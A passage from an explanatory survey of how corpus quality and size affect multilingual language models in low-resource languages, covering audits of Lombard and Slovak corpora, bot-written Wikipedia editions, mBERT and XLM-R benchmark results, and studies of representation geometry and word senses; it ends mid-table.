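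Filtering raised median precision from 13.8% to 43.9%, so the typical file was still mostly bad. Recall fell by 77.5%, meaning that filtering also removed more than three quarters of the good text. Precision improved the most for Lingala, from 8% to 80%, and Oromo, from 2% to 33%. But filtering cut Lingala from about 22,000 sentence pairs to 3,000 and Oromo from about 22,000 to 1,000, which Kreutzer and colleagues thought was probably too little to train on.

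Such losses matter much more for a language with 22,000 sentences than for one with billions of pages. Nobody can tell from reading the text whether a model would learn more from the filtered version or the original.

### Lombard in 2026

Corpora have grown a lot since 2021, but for some languages the new text is mostly junk. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) applied Kreutzer's method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 examples from each available corpus. NLLB, a parallel corpus, supposedly contains 8.7 million English–Lombard pairs, but only 1% of the sampled pairs were usable.

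For ordinary text, they sampled HPLT 3.0 and two other large multilingual collections, Glot500 and CulturaX. They counted natural and short text as usable, but not boilerplate. Multiplying each corpus's size by its usable share gives a rough estimate of how much usable Lombard text it contains.

| Corpus | Size | Usable share of sample | Size × usable share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | about 193,000 |
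| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | about 154,000 |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | about 340 |

HPLT 3.0 is 4.7 times the size of Glot500 but has only about a quarter more usable text, if both sizes are in the same unit. Signoroni and Rychlý don't give a unit. If HPLT's entries are whole web pages and Glot500's are single sentences, HPLT could have many times more usable text. The samples are also small. With sampling error, HPLT's usable total could be anywhere from about 113,000 to 318,000 and Glot500's from 122,000 to 187,000, so either corpus could have more even if the units match.

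The Lombard corpora have different problems. Most of the bad text in HPLT was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese, which a better language identifier might remove. Glot500 contained Romanian car advertisements. The CulturaX sample was all in Lombard, but 93% of it was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations. A better language identifier would not remove these stubs, because they are in Lombard.

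Signoroni and Rychlý also checked which varieties of Lombard the corpora contain. Lombard has no agreed spelling, and its western and eastern varieties differ. Only 3% of the valid HPLT text and 13% of the Glot500 text used eastern spellings. The figure for CulturaX was 98%, but bots wrote that text. Someone from Brescia or Bergamo would therefore find very little real writing in their own variety, even though an auditor using Kreutzer's labels would count these corpora as containing Lombard. The classification is uncertain because many sentences are too short to assign to a variety and only one person annotated them.

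### An AI agent audits Slovak

Reading 100 lines per language takes little work, but it will usually miss a problem that affects one line in a thousand, and it must be repeated for every new crawl. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent check the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which contains 26.5 million documents. The agent was a version of Claude that could run searches and counts by itself.

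The agent could count documents without limit but read no more than 300 per run. When it suspected a problem, it wrote a rule that picked out the affected documents, for example by web address, and counted the matches in the whole corpus. A native speaker then labelled samples from each rule, mixed with random documents, without being told where each came from. A document counted as defective if it wasn't Slovak or was junk.

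Three runs cost $2.21 to $2.84 each and produced seven rules. The speaker's labels supported six of them. For each of those six, 53% to 100% of the sampled documents were defective, compared with 8% (two of 25) of the random ones. The most important rule matched pages from a machine-generated content farm on free web-hosting addresses, which accounts for 1,408,437 documents, or 5.3% of the corpus, and 12.3% of all the words. The farm barely existed before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one 2023 crawl.

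FineWeb2's filters missed the farm because its pages were in Slovak and no two were similar enough to count as duplicates. Much stricter settings would have kept 86.6% of the farm but only 52% of everything else. The rule also makes mistakes, since only 14 of the 19 pages the speaker judged were defective.

The seventh rule picked out what the agent believed was a network of machine-translated sites. The speaker found only one defective document in 14. A readable machine translation would count as fine under these labels, so the result suggests that most of the pages weren't junk, but it doesn't show whether they were machine-translated.

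An agent may not be the best way to find such problems. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents chosen by simple methods and asked it to suggest rules. When they chose the documents that the language identifier was least sure about, the model suggested four rules that held up, for $1.03, while no agent run found more than three that did. The agent did supply exact counts, and its rules now run over the whole corpus in under a second, so anyone can apply them to the next crawl. The speaker's labels show how often a rule is right, but not how much junk the rules together miss.

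Slovak has about five million speakers, not many more than Lombard, but its web text is of much better quality. Slovak is a national language with a standard spelling, and its speakers write almost everything in it, while Lombard speakers mostly write in Italian.

### Text that nobody wrote

Kreutzer's labels are poorly suited to the Slovak farm and the Lombard stubs, because both are in the right language and a fluent stub counts as "correct, boilerplate". Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledged that they had no label for text that is correct but unnatural, and that they had not estimated how much of each corpus was machine-generated.

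Small-language Wikipedias have contained such text the longest, and mBERT was trained on Wikipedia alone. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) applied filters that developers normally use on raw web pages to every non-English edition. The filters removed characters in the wrong script, then articles with identical text, then near-duplicates.

The near-duplicate filter compared articles by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pieces of text that appear in both articles divided by the number that appear in either. If the similarity was above 0.85, the filter kept only one of the two. In the edition in Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines, it flagged articles on different regions that repeat the same sentences with a different name, population and area.

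Altogether the filters removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, since stubs are short. The near-duplicate filter alone removed 80% of the Cebuano edition's 6.1 million articles. An earlier estimate put that edition's share of bot-written articles at 99%, compared with 90% for Waray, another Philippine language, and 68% for Swedish. Removing only identical articles eliminated almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles. Many of these contained only the word *Ìtokasí*, meaning "reference".

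The size of a Wikipedia edition was again a poor guide to its quality. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much of each survived quality filtering. Swedish and Vietnamese landed in the third tier and Cebuano in the fourth, while 113 editions in the least-resourced languages made the top tier. The researchers took the smaller editions' success as a sign of dedicated moderators.

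That reading may be too favorable, because the filters detect repetition and foreign scripts but don't check the quality of the language. Machine-translated articles pass because each one has different text. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was easy to catch only because most of it was still in English, which uses a different alphabet. An English passage in a Yoruba article would get through because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

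The evidence on translated articles comes mostly from people who edit these Wikipedias. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier, he began by deleting almost everything in it. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated passages. These estimates are rough, but they are too high for a few careless editors to explain.

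404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, from early 2026, reports that Wikipedia editors have placed new restrictions on contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some of the translations had swapped sources or added sentences with no source.

Bad Wikipedia text can also affect a corpus that doesn't include Wikipedia. CC100's quality filter, for example, compares web pages with Wikipedia text. If a language's Wikipedia is mostly stubs and uncorrected machine translation, the filter will tend to keep web pages that read the same way.

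## Performance compared across languages within one model

mBERT learned only from Wikipedia, so the size of a language's Wikipedia shows how much text the model had in that language. This makes mBERT convenient for checking whether small corpora go with poor results. Wu and Dredze ran the check in 2020.

### mBERT in 99 languages

Wu and Dredze tested mBERT on three tasks. In name recognition, the model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and is scored by F1 over whole names. In part-of-speech tagging, it labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. In parsing, it identifies which word each other word depends on. They had labelled data for name recognition in 99 of mBERT's 104 languages, and for each of the other two tasks in 54.

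For each language, they fine-tuned and tested mBERT on examples in that language. A low score therefore can't come from a language's distance from English, as it can on XNLI. They compared mBERT with older systems that lacked BERT-style pretraining. The name recognition system came from Xiaoman Pan and colleagues (2017), and the system for the grammar tasks had won a 2018 parsing competition.

The comparison groups languages by the file size of their Wikipedias, from 10 megabytes for Yoruba to 15.5 gigabytes for English, and averages the name-recognition scores within each group. File size roughly doubles from one group to the next.

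| Wikipedia size | Languages | Examples | Older system | mBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–11 MB | 4 | Yoruba, Sicilian | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| 11–22 MB | 6 | Sundanese, Lombard | 91.6 | 81.3 |
| 22–44 MB | 19 | Swahili, Icelandic | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| 44–88 MB | 12 | Afrikaans, Tagalog | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| 88–177 MB | 15 | Hindi, Latvian | about 87 | about 91 |
| 177–354 MB | 15 | Greek, Thai | 84.7 | 91.3 |
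| 354–707 MB | 10 | Finnish, Turkish | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| 0.7–1.4 GB | 7 | Arabic, Swedish | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| 1.4–2.8 GB | 6 | Italian, Chinese | 89.1 | 84.3 |
| 2.8–5.7 GB | 4 | German, Russian | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| over 11 GB | 1 | English | 91.8 | 84.6 |

The first three rows contain 29 languages, about 30% of the total. On average, mBERT did worse on these languages than a system with no pretrained language model, and it did worse on 22 of the 29 individually, even though Google had repeated text from small Wikipedias more often during training to reduce the imbalance between languages.

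mBERT's scores don't rise steadily from group to group, though. The average is lowest in the third group, not the first, and scores drop again for some of the biggest languages. Wu and Dredze suspected that sharing a network with a hundred other languages hurts performance on the biggest ones.

The finding about the bottom 30% is based on name recognition, because Irish is the only one of those 29 languages with data for the grammar tasks. mBERT tagged 92.4% of Irish words correctly, against 90.6% for the older system. For languages with more than 88 MB of Wikipedia, the two systems' average tagging accuracy differed by less than three points, though mBERT was far ahead in a few cases, such as Armenian (94.6% against 71.9%). In parsing, mBERT was usually better at finding which word another depends on but worse at naming the relation between them.

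### Wikipedia size and labelled data

Wu and Dredze next asked what predicts mBERT's name-recognition score. They fitted a straight line to the 99 languages:

score = a + b × log₂(Wikipedia size)

The slope b came out at 0.015, so each doubling of a language's Wikipedia went with 1.5 more points of F1. The number of labelled training sentences predicted the score better, at 3.5 points per doubling. But the two are linked, because Pan and colleagues had built the labelled data from Wikipedia, and a bigger Wikipedia usually yielded more of it. With both factors in one equation, the result was:

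score = a + 0.029 × log₂(labelled sentences) − 0.014 × log₂(Wikipedia size)

The coefficient for Wikipedia size is now negative. Among languages with equal amounts of labelled data, a Wikipedia twice as large was associated with a score 1.4 points lower (confidence interval −2.2 to −0.6).

The first equation is confounded because its estimated effect of Wikipedia size includes the effects of everything that increases with it, such as labelled data. If labelled sentences roughly double when Wikipedia doubles, the two equations agree, because 2.9 points for the extra labels minus 1.4 for the larger Wikipedia gives 1.5.

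The printed coefficients are not quite consistent. When two factors rise together, adding the one with a negative coefficient to an ordinary regression should raise the other's coefficient, but the coefficient for labelled data fell from 0.035 to 0.029. The two figures may have been swapped in print, which would not affect the change of sign for Wikipedia size.

The regression shows that the 1.5 points can't be read as the effect of pretraining text, but it doesn't show that more Wikipedia text harms a model. Few languages have a lot of one kind of data and little of the other, so a handful of unusual cases can determine the sign of the estimated effect. English, Chinese and Japanese have huge Wikipedias but mediocre scores, probably for reasons unrelated to the amount of text. Wu and Dredze wrote that their analysis "can not give a causal answer", and went on to train new models for four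 low-resource languages.

### Cebuano and Waray

Wikipedia size can be a poor predictor of mBERT's performance, as two languages of the Philippines show. Cebuano's Wikipedia is in the same size group as the Italian and Chinese ones, but mBERT scored 72.4 in Cebuano, against 96.3 for the older system. In Waray, mBERT scored 78.0, against 94.9 for the older system. It scored above 91 in all 14 other languages in Waray's size group except Thai.

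Bots wrote most of the articles in both editions. An obvious explanation is that the gigabytes of Cebuano text contain a few sentence patterns with different names filled in, so mBERT had far less to learn from than the file size suggests. This is an inference, because Wu and Dredze don't discuss the two languages and didn't retrain mBERT without the bot articles.

A problem with this explanation is that the test text came from the same Wikipedias, so a model that had learned only the stub patterns should still do well on it. The older system's score of 96.3 suggests that the test was easy.

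A shortage of labelled examples may explain more. On Hugging Face, the Waray part of this dataset has 300 entries, 100 each for training, tuning and testing. Wu and Dredze don't name the version they used, but their smallest training sets also had 100 sentences. The counts in this table cover all three parts.

| Language | Wikipedia size | Labelled entries | mBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tajik | 22–44 MB | 300 | 68.6 |
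| Waray | 177–354 MB | 300 | 78.0 |
| Yoruba | 6–11 MB | 300 | 80.5 |
| Swahili | 22–44 MB | 3,000 | 88.9 |
| Uzbek | 44–88 MB | 3,000 | 94.0 |
| Tagalog | 44–88 MB | 12,000 | 95.4 |
| Swedish | 0.7–1.4 GB | 40,000 | 95.4 |

Waray's score is about what one would expect from its labelled data, regardless of the size of its Wikipedia. Bots also wrote most of the articles in the Swedish Wikipedia, but unlike Waray, Swedish has plenty of human writing.

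The bots may also be behind the shortage of labels. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people who prepared the common version of the dataset wanted equal numbers of people, places and organisations, so they counted the sentences for the rarest type and took only that many of each. They then rounded the training set down to 10,000, 1,000 or 100 sentences. A large Wikipedia full of stubs about towns and animal species may include very few organisations, and so end up with a tiny labelled set.

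### Labels that no person checked

Another weakness of WikiAnn, the name-recognition dataset, is that a program produced its labels. The program copied labels from English articles to linked articles in other languages, then trained on its own output to find more. In the English part, Lignos and colleagues found hundreds of odd results, such as "I was glad" marked as a place.

In smaller languages, many of the entries counted as sentences are not sentences. In the full dataset, 2,285 of the 3,438 Yoruba entries consist of a single name. An encoder's main advantage is that it processes words in context, which these entries lack.

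The comparison between mBERT and the older system may also be unfair. Pan and colleagues built both the older system and the labels, so the two may share mistakes. The older system scored 99.4 in Chechen and 98.7 in Malagasy, which is suspiciously high for languages with so little data. Lignos and colleagues point out that such a test only measures how well a model reproduces the automatic labelling.

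The amount of training data may differ too. The full dataset has over 3,000 entries for Yoruba, while the common version has 100 for training. Wu and Dredze say their comparison controls for the amount of labelled data. But if they fine-tuned mBERT on the small version and the older system's published scores came from the full one, part of the ten-point gap in the smallest languages is not due to pretraining.

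Other researchers have compared WikiAnn with labels made by people. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) gives results for 11 languages. In Swedish, a model fine-tuned on 20,000 WikiAnn sentences reached an F1 of 0.29, while one fine-tuned on 4,303 human-labelled sentences reached 0.89. In Igbo, with 100 sentences of each kind, the scores were 0.39 with WikiAnn and 0.72 with human labels. *Developing a Named Entity Recognition Dataset for Tagalog* (2023) reports many wrong labels and sentence fragments in the Tagalog part of WikiAnn.

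Differences between languages remain even with better labels. Lignos and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on MasakhaNER, a set of hand-labelled news texts in African languages. The model scored 90.5 in Hausa, 86.4 in Igbo, 78.2 in Yoruba, 70.6 in Amharic and 68.1 in Wolof. Adding all the WikiAnn data for each language changed these scores by less than two points, usually downward.

### The same examples in every language

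SIB-200, a topic classification dataset, avoids the problem of uneven labelled data by translating the same sentences into 204 languages. The model sorts each sentence into one of seven topics. *Exploring the Maze of Multilingual Modeling* (2023) found that mBERT and XLM-R do markedly better on SIB-200 in languages with more pretraining text. The link between corpus size and performance therefore holds even when every language has the same labelled data, which makes this result stronger evidence than Wu and Dredze's first regression.

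*What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal, 2024) used decision trees to compare pretraining size with other factors on the same dataset. A program builds a decision tree by finding the yes-or-no question about a language, such as "Is it written in the Latin script?" or "Does it make up less than this share of the training text?", that best separates high scores from low ones, then repeating the search within each group.

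For mBERT and XLM-R, the amount of pretraining text in a language was the best single predictor of performance, both across all languages and among those in the model's training data. Among languages that were not in the training data, the best predictor was whether the language is Indo-European.

Across all the models tested, including several decoders, the decision-tree splits on pretraining text mostly separated languages that were in the training data from those that were not. A decision tree also splits on only one feature at a time, so if well-resourced languages tend to be Indo-European and written in the Latin script, the feature that separates the languages slightly better can hide the effects of the others.

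A parsing study from 2026 fits this picture. In *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping*, a parser built on mBERT handled 28 languages without any labelled examples in them. It attached about 71% of words correctly in languages that mBERT had seen in pretraining and 42% in the others. Among the languages it had seen, the amount of text mattered less clearly:

- 67.5% with up to 50 MB (Breton, Tagalog, Yoruba)
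- 65.7% with 50 to 100 MB (Marathi, Welsh)
- 76.0% with more than 200 MB (Belarusian, Kazakh, Tamil, Telugu)

With two to four languages per group, one unusual language can change the order.

Newer models show the same broad gap. According to *ALEE* (2026), scores for sentence-embedding models (encoders adapted to produce one vector per sentence) also rise with the amount of text a language has in CC100. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) covers encoders that match captions with images. All of them did worse at finding the right match in low-resource languages, despite differences in size, design and training method. The paper concludes from earlier studies that more data and a better balance between languages have reduced the gap without closing it.

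*Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) is an exception. It extended existing models to new languages by adding vocabulary and continuing the pretraining, and found no significant correlation between the size of a language's corpus and the results. In the three languages where it compared kinds of text, web text gave better part-of-speech tagging and Wikipedia gave better name recognition. Corpus size may matter less when a model has already been trained on a hundred other languages.

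### XLM-R's checklist and the problem of script

A single score doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. In *XTREME-R*, Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) therefore had translators put simple question templates into 50 languages. The templates generate questions such as "Ben is smaller than Frank. Who is less small?" They fine-tuned the larger XLM-R on English question-answering examples only, then counted its errors on six tests.

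| Language | Error rate | Language | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnish | 23.2% | Japanese | 80.2% |
| English | 23.7% | Chinese | 82.2% |
| Georgian | 27.7% | Swahili | 83.0% |
| Hindi | 32.5% | Thai | 85.1% |
| Russian | 32.5% | Hebrew | 87.6% |
| Basque | 57.7% | Hausa | 98.5% |
| Gujarati | 76.8% | Yoruba | 99.9% |

The average was 52.4%. Ruder and colleagues found that two groups of languages scored lowest: those with little or no pretraining text, such as Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof, and some written in non-Latin scripts, such as Hebrew, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. Scarcity doesn't easily explain the second group, since Japanese and Chinese are common on the web.

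Script alone doesn't explain the differences either. Georgian has its own alphabet and far less text than Japanese, but XLM-R did nearly as well in Georgian as in English. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, which makes it harder to pick out the exact words of an answer, but Hebrew does. Russian has about fourteen times as many tokens as Hindi in CC100, but XLM-R had the same error rate in both.

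Some of the variation between languages probably comes from the tests. XLM-R got every question about telling a person's job from their nationality wrong in Hebrew and right in Arabic. In Marathi it failed every job question but made no errors on comparisons. All the questions in a test come from a few templates, so one awkward translation, or a quirk in how the scoring program matches answers, could spoil the whole test. The average error rate for a language is therefore less precise than reporting it to a decimal place implies.

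As with XNLI, fine-tuning only on English favours languages similar to English. Ruder and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up causes part of the gap to English on such tests, and that models fine-tuned in each language perform more evenly.

How a model splits words into tokens can affect scores too. Marone and colleagues' newer encoder beat XLM-R on most multilingual tests, including XNLI (77.1% against 74.6%), but did worse on WikiAnn (58.2 against 61.4). They suspect the cause is a tokenizer that doesn't consistently mark the space before a word. If so, the lower score is weak evidence of how well the model represents the languages.

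The model's developers added more than 1,700 languages in the last phase of training but found good, commonly used test data for only two of them, Tigrinya and Faroese. After fine-tuning for question answering in English only, the version with the added languages had an F1 of roughly 30 in Tigrinya and 75 in Faroese. The scores aren't directly comparable because the test sets differ, but Faroese had the advantage that the model had already learned Icelandic, a close relative.

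Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed research on these rival factors. They found that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers even out how text is split and encoded and how much of it a model is trained on. On this view, much of a language's apparent difficulty comes from how developers build models, including how much text they train them on.

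### Translation in 29 languages

Tests of chat models offer another comparison, in which researchers have more control over the test but know less about the training data. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 chat models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three AI judges then compared the returned English with the original and scored how much of the meaning had survived. These scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

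This design uses the same sentences for every language and doesn't require judges who can read Fijian or Khmer. Burkert and colleagues also had three professional linguists score 300 of the results. The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' averages at 0.78, and the correlation was equally high for low-resource languages.

One study used each language's share of Common Crawl pages as a stand-in for its share of the training data, which most developers keep secret. The correlation between the logarithm of the Common Crawl share and the average score was 0.86.

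| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Maltese is the clearest exception. It has about half a million speakers and one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl in the set, but it scores much closer to German than to Guarani. Burkert and colleagues point to its status as an official language of the European Union, which brings carefully translated parallel text and steady funding. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, and if it is right, a modest amount of good text can make up for a very small presence on the web.

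Related languages often have similar amounts of text, so language family could produce the correlation by itself. Burkert and colleagues checked this by averaging the languages within each family, which gave a correlation of 0.89 across 15 groups. The correlation was 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the other 19. Family is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the correlation.

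Script is harder to rule out. The program that counted the languages in Common Crawl probably undercounts those in non-Latin scripts. Tokenizers also handle these languages very differently. Google's needs at most 3.4 times as many tokens per character for other languages as for English, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's need 10 to 13 times as many for Khmer and Tigrinya. Burkert and colleagues measured this as a cost to users but did not test how much it lowers translation quality.

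They also caution that a low score reflects both the model's weakness in a language and the difficulty of translating between that language and English. They chose only languages with a settled written standard, which excludes Lombard, for example, whose corpora are messy and whose spelling is inconsistent.

The gap has narrowed in newer models. Across models released between 2024 and mid-2026, average scores trended up from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten lowest-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the highest-resource ones. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource group. A language's share of the web probably didn't change much in two years, so most of the improvement must have come from other sources, such as bigger models, better training or fuller use of existing text.

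## Whether fine distinctions of meaning are lost

An encoder can sort sentences well by topic and still give almost the same vector to "The doctor believes the treatment works" and "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The "less-nuanced" remark by Chang and colleagues suggests this kind of blurring for languages with small, messy corpora. Several research groups have measured something close to it, and their results mostly agree with the remark, but many of the tests can't separate two different faults.

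### Blurred or just misaligned

Most of these studies compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an encoder represented each sentence with two numbers instead of 768, and gave these vectors to the two sentences about the doctor in English and in two invented languages, P and Q.

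| Sentence | English | Language P | Language Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor believes it | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
| The doctor doesn't believe it | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) | (−1, 0) |

In language P, the two sentences have the same vector, so no program that works from the vectors can tell them apart. In language Q, their vectors are at right angles, as in English, so a program trained on examples in Q could separate them perfectly. But Q's "believes" sentence has the same vector as the English "doesn't believe" sentence, so a program that looks for its closest English match picks the wrong one. Rotating all of Q's vectors by 90 degrees would correct this mismatch, but only more training could separate the two sentences in P.

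P has a poor representation, while Q has one that is poorly aligned. Only a test in a single language can distinguish the two problems. If the test compares the language with English, or the model is fine-tuned on English examples, either problem could cause a low score.

### What the geometry study measured

The study that contains the "less-nuanced" remark didn't measure nuance. For each of 88 languages, Chang and colleagues ran 512 passages of 512 tokens from OSCAR through the smaller XLM-R, which gave them about 262,000 vectors per language at each layer of the network. They then took four steps:

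1. They averaged a language's vectors to get its mean, μ.
2. They found the directions in which the vectors vary most around that mean, and kept enough of them to cover most of the variation. The median was 335 directions out of a possible 768. These directions are the columns of a matrix V, and together with μ they define the language's subspace.
3. They flattened each vector x onto the subspace with the formula Proj(x) = VVᵀ(x − μ) + μ. This takes the difference between x and the mean, keeps only the part that lies along the chosen directions, and adds the mean back.
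4. They put the flattened vectors back into the network, let it finish its predictions, and checked how much worse it had become at filling in blanks.

For step 4 they used perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Flattening a language onto its own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, so the subspace's 335 or so directions hold most of what XLM-R uses to predict words in that language. Flattening it onto another language's subspace raised perplexity a lot. But when they first moved the other subspace so that it passed through the first language's mean, perplexity rose only moderately in the middle layers.

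They confirmed this by comparing the shapes of the subspaces directly. If K is a language's covariance matrix, the distance between languages A and B is √(Σ log²λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. If the two matrices are identical, every λ is 1 and the distance is 0. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance was about the same as that produced by rotating a language's subspace by less than five degrees, or by stretching it by a factor of less than 1.6. XLM-R seems to use much the same directions for most languages but to center each language at a different point.

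This is a real finding about how XLM-R organises languages, but it is weak evidence on whether the model represents Sundanese less precisely than German. The published results are averages over all 88 languages or over pairs of them, with no breakdown by corpus size. The perplexity measure also compares each language only with itself, so if XLM-R predicted Sundanese badly before flattening and slightly worse after it, the ratio would still look good. And two subspaces can have the same shape even if the model puts individual sentences in the wrong places in one of them.

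The OSCAR samples for Javanese and Sundanese had only 193,000 and 70,000 tokens, short of the 262,000 the method called for, and junk text in the samples could distort the result either way. Boilerplate hardly varies, so it would make a language seem to need fewer directions, while stray text in other languages would make it seem to need more.

### Rich and poor languages side by side

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, avoided both problems. They compared 30 languages, from English down to Wolof, using FLORES, a set of sentences that professionals have translated into many languages, so every language had the same clean content. They tested nine decoders rather than encoders, three each from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families.

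They took two measurements at each layer. The first was the average cosine similarity between 1,000 random pairs of tokens, which is high when the tokens' vectors point in similar directions. The second was IsoScore, which is 1 when the vectors vary equally along every dimension and falls when a few dimensions account for most of the variation. They then correlated both measurements with the size of each language's corpus in MADLAD-400, another collection drawn from Common Crawl, which they used because the models' developers don't disclose their training data. The table gives Spearman correlations for the final layer of the largest model in each family.

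| Model | Corpus size and cosine similarity | Corpus size and IsoScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Languages with less text are more crowded in all nine models. The effect is very strong in Llama and weak in Gemma, which has the broadest language coverage of the three model families. With 30 languages, a correlation of 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

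The languages in the study differ in more than corpus size. The three lower tiers consist entirely of languages spoken mainly in Africa, and the two upper tiers of European languages and Turkish. Amharic, the only one of the 30 languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet, shares no subword tokens with the others and didn't fit the trend. The trend holds among the other 29.

Vectors can also be crowded together and still be distinguishable. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. A program that learns to ignore the shared part can easily separate them.

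Meyer and Buys tested whether crowding does harm by trying to remove it. They gave all nine models further training on text in ten African languages, with and without an extra penalty equal to the average cosine similarity of the vectors. The penalty reduced similarity as intended, for example by 0.69 in the final layer of Qwen3 8B. But that model's average score on African-language tests was 25.3% with the penalty, compared with 25.2% after ordinary further training. The largest improvement in any of the nine models was 0.4 points, in Gemma 3 4B.

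Crowding is most likely a result of these models' failure to tell meanings apart. If it were the cause, spreading the vectors out should have helped more than it did. A model that has learned few distinctions in Wolof will put Wolof tokens close together, and pushing them apart afterwards doesn't teach it the distinctions.

### Words with several senses

A more direct test is whether an encoder separates the senses of one word. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, tested this in English, French, Spanish and Greek. They compared words with a single sense, such as "hotel", to words with several, such as "room" (a chamber, some space, or an opportunity). For each word, they took ten sentences containing it and averaged the cosine similarities between its ten vectors. A good encoder should give "hotel" similar vectors in all ten sentences and "room" more varied ones.

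English BERT did this clearly. It even gave "room" more varied vectors than "hotel" when all ten sentences used "room" in the same sense, so it had learned in pretraining that "room" can have several meanings. mBERT ranked the groups in the same order in English, but in the other three languages it distinguished them less clearly than BERT models trained on each language alone. Its vectors for random pairs of words were also more similar, which means that its vectors are packed more closely together.

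Crowding again mattered less than one might expect. Garí Soler and Apidianaki trained a simple classifier to predict from the similarities whether a word has one sense or several. The table shows the better of two versions for each model, next to a classifier that used only word frequency.

| Language | Single-language BERT | mBERT | Word frequency only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 79% | 77% | 77% |
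| French | 58% | 66% | 61% |
| Spanish | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Greek | 70% | 65% | 63% |

The test sets had 126 words each, so any of these figures could be off by seven or eight points. mBERT did about as well as the specialised models and hardly better than word frequency. A program assigned the sense labels for Spanish, French and Greek. Its labels were right about 82% of the time in Spanish and 72% in French, and nobody had checked the Greek ones.

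None of the four languages is short of text. Even Greek had more Wikipedia text than over half of mBERT's languages. The study compares a shared model with specialised ones, so it provides evidence about what is lost when languages share a model, but little about the effect of small corpora.

### Word-in-context tests

The standard test of word senses is word-in-context. A model gets two sentences that share a word, such as one about a bat leaving a cave and one about someone swinging a bat, and must label the word's meaning as the same or different. Guessing gets 50%. *XL-WiC* (2020) extended the test from English to 12 more languages and found that multilingual models transfer sense distinctions from English reasonably well, but that single-language models did much better when there was plenty of training data in the target language.

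Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, collected several such datasets covering 28 languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R and mBERT on one language at a time, tested them on the others, and correlated accuracy with the amount of pretraining text in the tested language. The correlation was strong on most datasets, including one on words whose meanings have changed over time. They found no correlation on XL-WiC and couldn't explain why.

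This is the closest to a direct confirmation of the claim for XLM-R, but the method doesn't rule out the misalignment explanation. The program labels two uses of a word as having the same sense if the cosine distance between their vectors is below a threshold, which is set on the language used for fine-tuning. If another language's vectors are all closer together, a threshold set on English will label too many pairs "same", even if the distances put the pairs in exactly the right order. That would lower the score without any loss of distinctions.

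Fine-tuning can also teach a model a good deal by itself. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested MuRIL, an encoder pretrained only on Indian languages and English. It did well in German after fine-tuning on German sense pairs. A decent score on this kind of test therefore doesn't prove that pretraining gave the model good representations.

Few word-sense tests existed for languages with little data until *SenWiCh* (Goworek, Karlcut and colleagues, 2025), for which native speakers annotated sentences in ten such languages. The paper's "low-resource" languages include Polish and Korean, which have plenty of text on the web but few datasets of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R on English sentence pairs, then gave a second version some extra training in the test language. These are the results for seven of the ten languages.

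| Language | English training only | English, then the test language |
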